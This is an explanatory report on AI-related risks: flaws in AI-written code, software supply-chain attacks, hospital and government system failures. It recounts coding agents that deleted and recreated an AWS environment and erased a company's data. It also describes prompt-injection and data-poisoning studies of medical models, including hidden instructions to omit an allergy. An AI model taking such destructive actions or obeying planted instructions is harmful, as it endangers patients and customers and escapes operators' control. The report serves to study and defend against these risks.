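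In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave three AI coding tools identical prompts and had Claude Code review the resulting automation scripts. Of the 17 types of flaw it identified, nine appeared in code from all three tools and 14 in code from at least two. A company that switches from one tool to another may therefore get many of the same flaws.

*SWE-chat* (2026) examines how programmers use coding agents in their own projects. In 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project, and agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. A scanning program found new flaws in agent-written changes at about 3.8 times the rate for people working alone and 3.2 times the rate for people and agents working together. The shared work therefore had only about 1.2 times the flaw rate of the human work,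 which suggests that leaving people out matters more than using AI. But programmers may mostly let agents work alone on quick experiments, where security is a low priority. The scanner also works by flagging suspicious patterns, some of which attackers may be unable to exploit.

The Linux study, *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), is more favourable to AI. It feeds random input to standard utilities rewritten by AI agents and to the latest human-written versions. The comparison is fair because the human code is of release quality. However, random input mainly reveals crashes, so it would miss a flaw that shows a patient's file to the wrong person. The utilities are also old and well documented, which makes them easier to rewrite than a hospital's billing system.

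Even if AI-written code is safer, a company that halves its flaws per line but triples its output ends up with 50% more flaws. AI may also spread old flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes how an agent that reads existing code for guidance can use a vulnerable passage as a template for new code.

### Packages that do not exist

AI models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Suppose a programmer asks for code to read hospital scans, and the model suggests a made-up package called "medscan-reader". Normally, trying to install it would just produce an error. But an attacker who has asked models similar questions may have already registered the name on PyPI and filled the package with malware. Installing it would then run the attacker's code on the programmer's computer. If an AI agent installs packages by itself, no person gets a chance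 to question the name first.

The trick depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) found that they often do. At least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. When the researchers reran prompts that had produced an invented name ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may invent fewer names, particularly if they can search a package index first.

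### The theft of Drift's access tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole data from many companies through Drift, a chatbot and marketing tool owned by Salesloft. Drift connected to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers. For each connection, Drift held an access token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a password.

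From March to June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where programmers store code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated processes. CyberScoop reports that they then entered Drift's Amazon cloud account and took the customers' tokens. MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* dates most of the thefts from Salesforce customers to between 8 and 18 August.

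Heal Security's *Salesloft Drift Cyberattack Linked to GitHub Compromise and OAuth Token Theft* reports that the attack affected over 700 organisations. By early September, 22 companies, including Cloudflare and several security companies, had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* adds that some of the stolen support tickets contained passwords or keys belonging to the victims' customers, which could have let the attackers reach those customers too.

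AI was incidental to this attack. The tokens would have been just as useful to the attackers if Drift had been an appointment calendar. Salesloft's public account did not explain how the attackers first got into GitHub. The case matters for AI because each new assistant that a company connects to its records may need similar tokens.

### From a security scanner to the European Commission

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began with Trivy, a free program that checks software for security flaws. In late February, attackers used a misconfigured automatic process to steal a powerful token from Trivy's GitHub project. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, says in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the team replaced its keys on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version. They also redirected nearly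 all the version labels of an add-on that runs Trivy automatically, so organisations received a new version without asking for one. The malware copied keys and passwords before the real scan began, and users then saw the normal results.

The attackers used one of the stolen keys to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says they were available for 2 hours 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. FutureSearch, using PyPI's download logs, counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures imply about 780 downloads a minute, compared with about 1,700 normally for LiteLLM, so nearly half of all installations were taking the newest version automatically. Waiting even one day before installing new releases would have avoided both versions.

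The number of victims is also in dispute. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) cites a finding by the security company CloudSEK that the LiteLLM attack took keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. But Codekeeper reports that another company, SOCRadar, counted 2,188 organisations, 95% of which had lost their data before the bad LiteLLM versions appeared. If SOCRadar is right, only about 110 of those organisations lost data through LiteLLM, and most of the damage came through Trivy.

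CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used Trivy to enter the European Commission's cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. The Commission had received the malicious version of Trivy through its normal updates, according to Security Affairs' *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says*. The theft affected up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, at least 29 of them outside the Commission. In this cascade, a theft at Trivy led to one at the Commission, which exposed other bodies' data.

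AI's contribution is less clear. Robert reports that a self-described autonomous account attacked Trivy and six other projects in February. BoostSecurity linked the account to a particular GitHub user, and the self-description is weak evidence that an AI agent was in charge. A person could have exploited the same misconfiguration. Robert also describes malware that instructed AI assistants on programmers' computers to gather data and upload it to GitHub, but found no public sign that any assistant had followed the instructions. LiteLLM was an attractive target partly because it handles keys to AI services, but otherwise the chain would have worked without AI.

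Krebs attributes these attacks to TeamPCP, a loose group of criminals that became prominent in late 2025. Its best-known tool is Shai-Hulud, a worm that uses programmers' stolen keys to add malicious code to the packages they maintain. When other programmers install those packages, the worm steals their keys too and spreads through their packages. In the branching model, R can easily exceed 1 when the victims maintain popular packages. In May 2026, a wave of attacks known as Mini Shai-Hulud put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. The same month, TeamPCP offered $1,000 for the largest attack using the worm's published code, measured by downloads of the compromised packages. None of this depended on AI. Vicens (2026) reports in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* that Australian police charged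 two men in August.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

AI tools played a larger part when attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by the company's director of security and an engineer, explains what happened.

The company had built an experimental platform on which AI agents could propose changes to its code. Staff had given the platform a GitHub token from the organisation owner's account instead of one limited to that task. On 27 May someone accidentally published the platform's master key in a public file. Staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and take the owner's token, which gave access to every code project the company had on GitHub. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.

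A new release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, so the change made the attack harder to notice but was probably not necessary for it.

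The malicious version appeared at 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and PyPI stopped distributing it at 13:23. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in, so the number affected is unknown. The download count is a poor estimate of that number because one company's automated systems may download a package hundreds of times.

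This attack depended on the agent platform, but no AI model made a bad decision, and an ordinary program with the same token would have been equally dangerous. The weak point existed because the company wanted AI agents to propose code changes and gave the platform that token so they could. As with Trivy, the attacker also relied on a key that staff knew about and had not cancelled.

### Outages blamed on coding agents

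In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed for 13 hours. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had run into a problem while working alone and decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

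Amazon blamed an AWS outage on "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls — not AI" in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down By Its AI*. Amazon said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. It called a newspaper's report of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

These accounts of the December failure differ more about blame than about events. The permissions made the deletion possible, but if the employees are right, an AI agent chose to make it. A careful engineer with the same permissions would probably have looked for a smaller repair first, so AI was probably a cause. Only Amazon's logs could settle the question. Customers temporarily couldn't view their bills, but they didn't lose the servers that ran their businesses, and nobody has reported that the failure spread to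 other services.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after more than 22,000 users reported trouble with Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one recent incident involved AI tools, and that the cause was a human mistake that Amazon's systems allowed to spread too far. Amazon sells AI coding tools and has an interest in defending them, but outsiders lack the records to contradict its account.

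In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, said that a coding agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. That is too little time for a person to read a command and stop it. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane held the makers of the agent and its model responsible, while many people online blamed Crane.

Broader counts of incidents add little. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells protection against such damage, lists 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. The list shows that these accidents happen, but not how often. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. A low failure rate could produce this figure. If each AI-written change had a one in a thousand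 chance of causing an outage, an organisation that made 1,600 such changes would have an 80% chance of at least one outage, as it would with human-written changes that failed at the same rate.

### The load on maintainers

The people who maintain open-source packages, many of them volunteers, have to check every report of a flaw. AI first made this harder by producing convincing but false reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In January 2026 he ended its cash rewards for reported flaws after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. But a few months earlier, he had praised a researcher whose AI tools found dozens of real mistakes in curl.

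More accurate reports can create even more work. Suppose checking a report takes an hour and repairing a real flaw takes five. If 5 reports in 100 are real, the maintainer spends 100 hours checking and 25 repairing. If 90 are real, the checking still takes 100 hours but the repairs take 450. The time is much better spent, but a volunteer may not have it, which would help explain why maintainers have repaired so few of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

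Package indexes have a similar problem. PyPI receives 700–800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers to report malicious ones. In the March attack on LiteLLM, the first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour 12 minutes to act on it. For some packages, PyPI now withdraws a release automatically when enough trusted people report it.

AI could take over some of the checking and repair. Mozilla's work on Firefox is encouraging, but Mozilla has paid staff who can judge each repair, and the two models that Mierczuk and colleagues tested on difficult flaws seldom repaired them. A more modest use would be to have AI review code before anyone runs it. In Kahn and Hastings's study, Claude Code found flaws in every script that the other tools had written, so such a review could have caught many of them. Nobody has yet shown how much these reviews lower the number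 of flaws in finished products. People already filter out some AI-written code. They kept only about 60% of what agents wrote in *SWE-chat*, and the higher flaw rate was in the code they kept.

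## What digital failures do to hospitals and where AI adds to the risk

The best measurements of how digital failures affect hospitals come from failures that AI did not cause. They show how much harm follows when hospital computers stop working, and therefore how much harm AI could add by making such failures more common or harder to work around.

### The CrowdStrike outage, measured from outside

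No US agency monitors whether hospitals' computers are working. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore used signs of failure visible on the public internet to study the effects of CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024. The researchers were already scanning hospital networks to detect ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. They had usable data for 2,232 US hospitals, nearly all of which used records software from Epic, the country's largest supplier.

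The researchers ran a program that contacted each hospital's internet addresses every three hours and counted how many answered. They recorded an outage when the count moved at least two standard deviations from its usual level over the previous two weeks. A second program checked every two and a half hours whether the interface that lets outside software request patient records was responding.

Together, the two methods found disruption at 759 hospitals, or 34%. The address scans alone found 460 of these, the interface checks alone found 206, and both found the other 93. The interface checks recorded 128 failures that day, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before. About 58% of services recovered within six hours, and about 8% took more than two days.

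Four researchers then tried to work out what each of 1,098 failed services did, mostly by visiting its web page and reading the page's code. They classed 239 services (22%) as patient-facing, including fetal monitors, programs for viewing scans, and a system for sending documents when a patient moves between hospitals. Another 169 helped run the hospital, for example by storing staff rotas, and 58 supported research. The other 631 were either unrelated to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

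The true number of affected hospitals could be higher or lower than 759. The scans had trouble detecting cloud services and anything behind a firewall, so they probably missed some failures. But counts also fall by chance. If they follow a bell curve, about 2% of hospitals would fall two standard deviations below their usual level in any one scan. The study compares the outage with ordinary days only for the records interface. Some failures may also have had another cause, because Tully and colleagues did not check which hospitals ran CrowdStrike's software, and one of Microsoft's cloud regions had failed the previous evening. The study had no patient data, so it shows that tools for patient care stopped but not that anyone was harmed.

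*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the same day at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. Its computers crashed 8,647 times, affecting about 60% of its devices. Restarting fixed most of them, and staff repaired 729 by hand. The records system kept running, partly because many of the servers that deliver it were idle when the update arrived just after midnight. Nurses could still give medicines with the help of work phones the group had handed out a few months earlier.

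Dennis and colleagues, who work for ECU Health, say that care continued with minimal disruption. They also admit that two hours passed between the first reports of crashes and the call to the executive on duty. The same update might have done much more damage at noon, so the number of crashed computers is a poor guide to the harm.

### Two suppliers that hospitals could not replace

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that passes bills, insurance approvals and prescriptions between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. They had used a stolen password to enter a system that did not require a second proof of identity. When the company disconnected its network, hospitals whose own computers still worked could no longer send bills or confirm that an insurer would pay for a treatment.

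The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the following month. Of these, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported effects on patient care, such as delays in approving treatment. The association was lobbying for financial help at the time, and its survey did not count patients who came to harm. Dennis and colleagues report that the attack also exposed data on 190 million people.

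This was a common-mode failure, but the financial damage spread more slowly, as hospitals ran short of cash. Billing systems matter to patients because a hospital that cannot collect money will eventually struggle to buy medicines and pay nurses.

On 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled most of the systems at Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several large hospitals in south-east London. Doctors who could not quickly match a patient's blood type used type O blood, which is safe for nearly everyone. This extra demand and a shortage of donors reduced the country's stock of type O, and in late July the blood service asked hospitals across England to save it for essential cases.

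The two worst-affected hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. In 2025, King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death. The incident, which did not require any AI, is one of the clearest recorded cascades in healthcare, because a failure at one company's laboratories disrupted hospitals in London and then helped cause a blood shortage across England.

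### Ransomware, deaths and neighbouring hospitals

The best evidence that ransomware kills patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US government insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The appendix to the published version compares attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. Hospitals that are attacked may differ from those that aren't, but this comparison should isolate the effect of an attack if the timing of attacks is close to random.

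Neprash and colleagues found that the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. If three in every hundred such patients would normally die, about four would die during an attack. The researchers focused on these patients because an attack changes who arrives afterwards. If ambulances take heart attack patients elsewhere, for example, the hospital's death rate might fall even though its care had worsened.

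In the earlier draft, McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in most of the patients displaced from attacked hospitals, with no sign of more deaths among those nearby hospitals' own inpatients. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in England. Hospitals infected in the 2017 attack admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but total activity across the health service did not change significantly.

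Studies of a single severe attack are less reassuring. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, examined a month-long attack in 2021 on a group of four hospitals in San Diego. Emergency visits rose by 15% at the neighbouring hospitals they studied. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024) studied patients taken to two neighbouring hospitals after their hearts had stopped. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it, then returned to 41%. The three periods together included only 44 of these patients, so chance could explain part of the drop. A local effect of this kind could easily be lost in an average across many attacks, most of them milder.

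Neighbouring hospitals can take diverted patients only if they are still working. If an attack made one of a city's five equal-sized hospitals turn away 20% of its patients, the other four would each take 5% more, which they could probably manage. If a shared supplier failed and four of the hospitals each turned away 20%, the fifth would have to take 80% more. Findings from attacks on single hospitals are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an AI tool failed across a whole region.

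### How many hospitals use the same AI tools

AI note-taking is already common enough for one supplier's failure to reach hundreds of hospitals. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), published in the American Journal of Managed Care, covers 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic's records system in June 2025. Of these, 1,744 (62.6%) had adopted an AI note-taking tool. A hospital counted as an adopter if its parent organisation had installed a tool or was still installing one, so some may not have been using it yet. However, the figure is a year and a half old, and adoption has probably grown since.

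Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, made up more than 80% of installations, so the most popular must have had at least 27%, or about 465 hospitals. That is more than half the number of hospitals with detectable disruption in the CrowdStrike study, although losing a note-taking tool matters much less than losing the computers it runs on. If two of the three products share a language model or cloud provider, a single failure could affect more hospitals, but the adoption study did not examine this.

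Busier hospitals were more likely to have adopted a tool. After adjusting for size, finances and other differences, the researchers estimated that 73% of hospitals with the most patients per employee had adopted one, compared with 62% of those with the fewest. Busy hospitals have the most to gain from a tool that saves time, but they would also find it hardest to cope if they lost it.

Other uses of AI are spreading too. *Potential downsides of healthcare's growing dependence on AI* (Perez, 2026) cites a survey of 2,174 US hospitals in which 31.5% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to start within a year. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) reports that security teams lack the capacity to monitor all the new technology, and that unapproved tools have led to breaches.

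### What a hospital loses when an AI tool stops

If a note-taking tool stops working, no draft appears and the doctor notices at once. In a clinic with 20 patients, a tool that saves four minutes on each note saves 80 minutes. Without it, the last patients wait more than an hour longer, or the doctor finishes the notes in the evening and forgets some details. This is disruptive and tiring, but it rarely puts anyone in immediate danger.

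The loss is different when a tool ranks scans by urgency. Suppose 40 brain scans are waiting, a radiologist reads one every five minutes, and one of them shows a bleed. A good ranking tool puts that scan first, so the radiologist finishes reading it within five minutes. If the tool stops and the list returns to order of arrival, the radiologist finishes reading it after about an hour and 40 minutes on average. A doctor who suspected a bleed would phone the radiologist, so the patient in most danger is one whose doctor had not suspected a bleed.

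An alarm that warns of a patient getting worse can fail without anyone noticing, because a quiet ward is also what staff see when every patient is well. The danger grows if they have come to rely on the alarm. For example, if nurses used to check each patient every two hours and now check every four, the average time before they notice a sudden decline rises from one hour to two when the alarm is off. (All these figures are invented.)

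| AI tool | What staff see when it stops | What patients lose | How staff can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | No draft appears | Some of the doctor's time | Type the notes |
| Ranking scans | A list in a different order, which is easy to miss | Early reading of urgent scans that nobody suspected | Phone the radiologist about worrying cases |
| Warning of decline | Nothing unusual | Early treatment | Check every patient more often |

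Part of this comparison reverses when the AI gives wrong answers. A tired doctor may miss a wrong dose in a draft, but staff quickly notice an alarm that goes off too often. They may respond by ignoring it.

Perez argues that hospitals should prepare for working without AI just as they keep generators for power cuts. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the backup for an AI tool is usually a person's skill, which may fade if nobody uses it.

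### Whether an AI failure has already harmed patients

There appears to be no documented case of an outage of a hospital AI tool harming a patient, or of a failure spreading between hospitals through such a tool. When November's Microsoft outage disabled Copilot, hospitals reported trouble with email rather than with AI.

The closest recorded case to a cascading AI failure in hospitals is a shared error rather than an outage. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied Epic's sepsis warning tool in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. Patient numbers at the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses complained.

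The tool was trained on data from patients before Covid, and the new disease changed its behaviour in many hospitals at once. This was a common-mode failure, at least where the alerts were wrong. Some alerts were probably right, since Covid can cause sepsis and the remaining patients were sicker than usual. The study did not show that anyone was harmed, but false alarms take up nurses' time, which was very scarce then.

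The lack of documented harm is only weak evidence that AI tools are safe. When a clinic runs late because its note-taking tool has failed, the delay looks much like any other, and a missed warning leaves no obvious trace. Still, well over a thousand hospitals have AI tools, so an outage that endangered many patients at once would probably have become public.

### Hidden instructions and corrupted medical data

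Medical AI also gives attackers a way to harm patients without stopping any computers. A language model reads instructions and information in the same form, so it can mistake text in a document for a command. Suppose a patient's referral letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to leave out the patient's penicillin allergy. An AI tool that summarises the letter can read this text, which the doctor cannot see, and might omit the allergy. The attacker does not need to break into the hospital's systems, because the hospital accepts letters from outside every day.

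*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack in simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Instructions planted in the conversations told the models to recommend an unsafe treatment. The models did so in 102 of 108 conversations (94%). In the most dangerous group of scenarios, which included drugs that can severely damage a fetus, the attack succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations.

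Attackers can also put instructions in images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) tested 594 attacks on four models that can read medical images. Some of the attacks used text too small or faint for a person to notice. All four models were vulnerable, and the hidden text could make them overlook a visible tumour. Specialised programs that rank scans do not follow written instructions, so this attack would not work on them, although other kinds of tampering might.

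An attacker can also corrupt a model by adding false information to its training data. In one test in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training text with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital relying on those tests would not have detected the problem. But the researchers also built a checker that compared the models' answers with a database of established medical facts, and it caught about 92% of the harmful content.

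Either kind of attack could affect many hospitals at once if the attacker corrupts a model before its maker sells it or hides an instruction in a widely used drug guide.

These experiments show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they are. The models tested were small or are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist hidden instructions. The simulated conversations had no doctor to reject a dangerous recommendation. There appears to be no confirmed case of criminals using either method to harm a hospital's patients, perhaps mainly because ransomware pays better.

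### The hospital attacks of autumn 2026

On 26 October, staff at the University of New Mexico's health system found an intruder's activity on its network at about 11 a.m. Employees received a phone alert to turn off and unplug their desktop computers, according to *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026). From 12:30 to 2:30 p.m., the health system sent ambulances to other hospitals in Albuquerque and Santa Fe. It also suspended outpatient surgery for the day. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics.

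Its main hospital is the only one in New Mexico equipped for the most serious injuries, so even two hours could have mattered to someone in a car crash. But the main systems were working again the next day. Officials said the attack had reached some staff computers but no core systems or servers. *Hacker Group Claims UNM Hospital Cyberattack, Then Apologizes and Offers Patients $2,500* (Torpey, 2026) reports a very different account from BYOD, a new ransomware group, which claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines. BYOD then apologised, said it had not known that some of the machines helped to treat patients, and offered to unlock those for free. The university has not confirmed the group's claims and says it made no concessions.

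If the officials are right, the staff caused much of the disruption by disconnecting computers to stop the attack from spreading. That was probably sensible, because a two-hour diversion is much less disruptive than weeks without records, which the University of Mississippi Medical Center went through after a ransomware attack earlier in the year.

Several other hospitals had system disruptions at about the same time. University Hospitals in Cleveland lost critical systems a few days before the New Mexico attack, according to *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (Greig, 2026). Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska, diverted critical patients and switched to paper, according to *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (DysruptionHub, 2026). Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California disconnected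 its systems after a cyber incident, and its pharmacy warned of prescription delays, according to *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident* (Topping, 2026).

In the New Hampshire incident, Monadnock Community Hospital began diverting ambulances on 9 November and was still doing so on 3 December, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). By then Cheshire Medical Center, which was also under strain, had asked ambulance crews to take non-critical patients elsewhere. This looks like a short cascade that spread between the hospitals through ambulances rather than software.

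These five autumn incidents became public within about four weeks, which seems to be more than usual. Van Alstin (2026), in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*, reports a count by the Health Management Academy that averages about one attack a month. However, the academy relied on news reports and announcements, which may have missed attacks on small hospitals like the one in Falls City, and some months will be busy by chance. The five incidents fit the general rise in attacks this autumn but are too few to confirm it.

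Nobody has established that AI played a part in any of the five cases. Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* describes the attackers targeting healthcare as increasingly enabled by AI. Even if that is true in general, it may not be true of these cases. The New Mexico attack came five days after the PHP patches were released, but there is no known link, and the university has not said how the attackers got in. According to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026), the FBI was still examining the evidence in late October.

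Investigators can sometimes tell when attackers have used AI. According to *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026), the security company Bitdefender concluded that criminals had combined human and AI methods in a September attack on a group of British schools. AI's role in the hospital attacks should count as unknown until someone publishes similar evidence about them.

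## How AI failures can spread through government services

A person whose government wrongly refuses them a benefit cannot apply to another government for it, whereas a patient whose hospital has closed can often go to another one. Only officials can correct the wrong refusal, and the person goes without the benefit until they do.

Mistakes can also spread across government because agencies act on one another's records. For example, agencies may use a tax office's income figure to set someone's benefits and rent support. Many of the computers involved are old. A British parliamentary committee reported in March 2025 that about 28% of central government's systems were outdated. In the United States, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, warned of more outages while agencies and companies modernise their systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech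 Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). Old systems often exchange records in overnight batches, so a wrong entry can reach other agencies before anyone checks it.

### One misread payslip

Suppose a part-time cleaner receives a benefit of £700 a month and uploads her December payslip. It shows £900 for the month and £8,100 for the tax year so far. An AI tool at the benefits agency records the £8,100 as her monthly pay.

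The agency stops her benefit and decides that she must repay December's £700. Its debt unit asks the tax office to put her £300 tax refund towards the debt. The council helps with rent for anyone who receives the benefit, so it stops her rent support too when it sees that her benefit has ended. AI caused this cascade, although every office after the first followed its own rules.

The cleaner's employer also reports her pay to the tax office, so comparing the two figures would have caught the error on the first day. Correcting it later is harder because four offices hold the wrong figure or a decision based on it. If each independently has a 90% chance of fixing its own records within a month, the chance that all four do is 66%. An office that hasn't fixed its copy may also send the wrong figure back to the others in the next exchange.

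### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme used a simple rule, not machine learning. It took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it equally among 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

This works for someone with a steady wage. But someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would truthfully report no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. The rule counted A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights, so the person seemed to have hidden A$13,000. People who could not find old payslips to disprove such a figure often ended up with a debt.

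Staff had previously made about 20,000 of these checks a year, but the automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, sometimes through private debt collectors or by keeping tax refunds. It kept a refund of about A$1,700 from Deanna Amato, who supposedly owed about A$2,750 from her time as a student. After she sued, the government recalculated the debt from her actual pay and found that she owed A$1.48.

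Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, and a tribunal member ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not concede the point until November 2019. It announced refunds in 2020. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

A modern AI model could probably have read people's payslips and avoided many of these errors. It would not have solved the larger problem, which was that officials kept using a method they had good reason to think was wrong. AI might even have made the scheme harder to challenge, because its errors could have been harder to show than the flaw in dividing by 26, which anyone could check with a calculator.

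### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Machine learning played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see why they had scored so high, so having a person in charge of each case gave parents little protection.

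Much of the harm came from a harsh reading of the law. A parent who could not prove a small payment to a childcare provider might have to repay a whole year's benefit, which could exceed €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. Parents had faced such demands before the model existed, so the model did not create the penalty, though it helped determine which parents were penalised.

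The tax authority also kept a separate list of about 270,000 people whom it linked to possible fraud, and shared some of the entries with other public bodies. It refused payment plans to some people it considered fraudulent, which could turn a disputed benefit into a lasting debt.

The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in August 2017, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for full compensation in 2025. In both countries, more than two years passed between a clear official warning and a public admission, a long exposure for people who could not switch to another provider.

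### What governments use AI for now

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in July 2025 that 11 agencies had reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

According to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, the agencies' latest inventories show that Department of Commerce staff use Anthropic's Claude to write analytical reports and make charts. A national laboratory in Idaho has been testing Claude for programming, and Customs and Border Protection uses several suppliers, including Anthropic, to summarise documents and draft text. These are mostly office tasks in which a person can read the result before it affects anyone outside the agency. This gives some protection, but an officer who trusts a faulty summary can still make the wrong decision.

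Low prices have made it easy for agencies to adopt these tools without thinking much about losing them. The Hill reports that a government-wide deal let agencies use Anthropic's technology at almost no cost. White House rules from April 2025 require a fail-safe for "high-impact" AI, such as a tool that helps decide who receives a benefit. A fail-safe might switch off a faulty tool, but staff would still need a downtime procedure to do the work without it. No public audit appears to show how many agencies have written or practised one for their AI tools.

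### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to drop its demand for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. PBS reports that most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months because the technology was already part of military platforms, but FedScoop reports that the six months applied to agencies in general.

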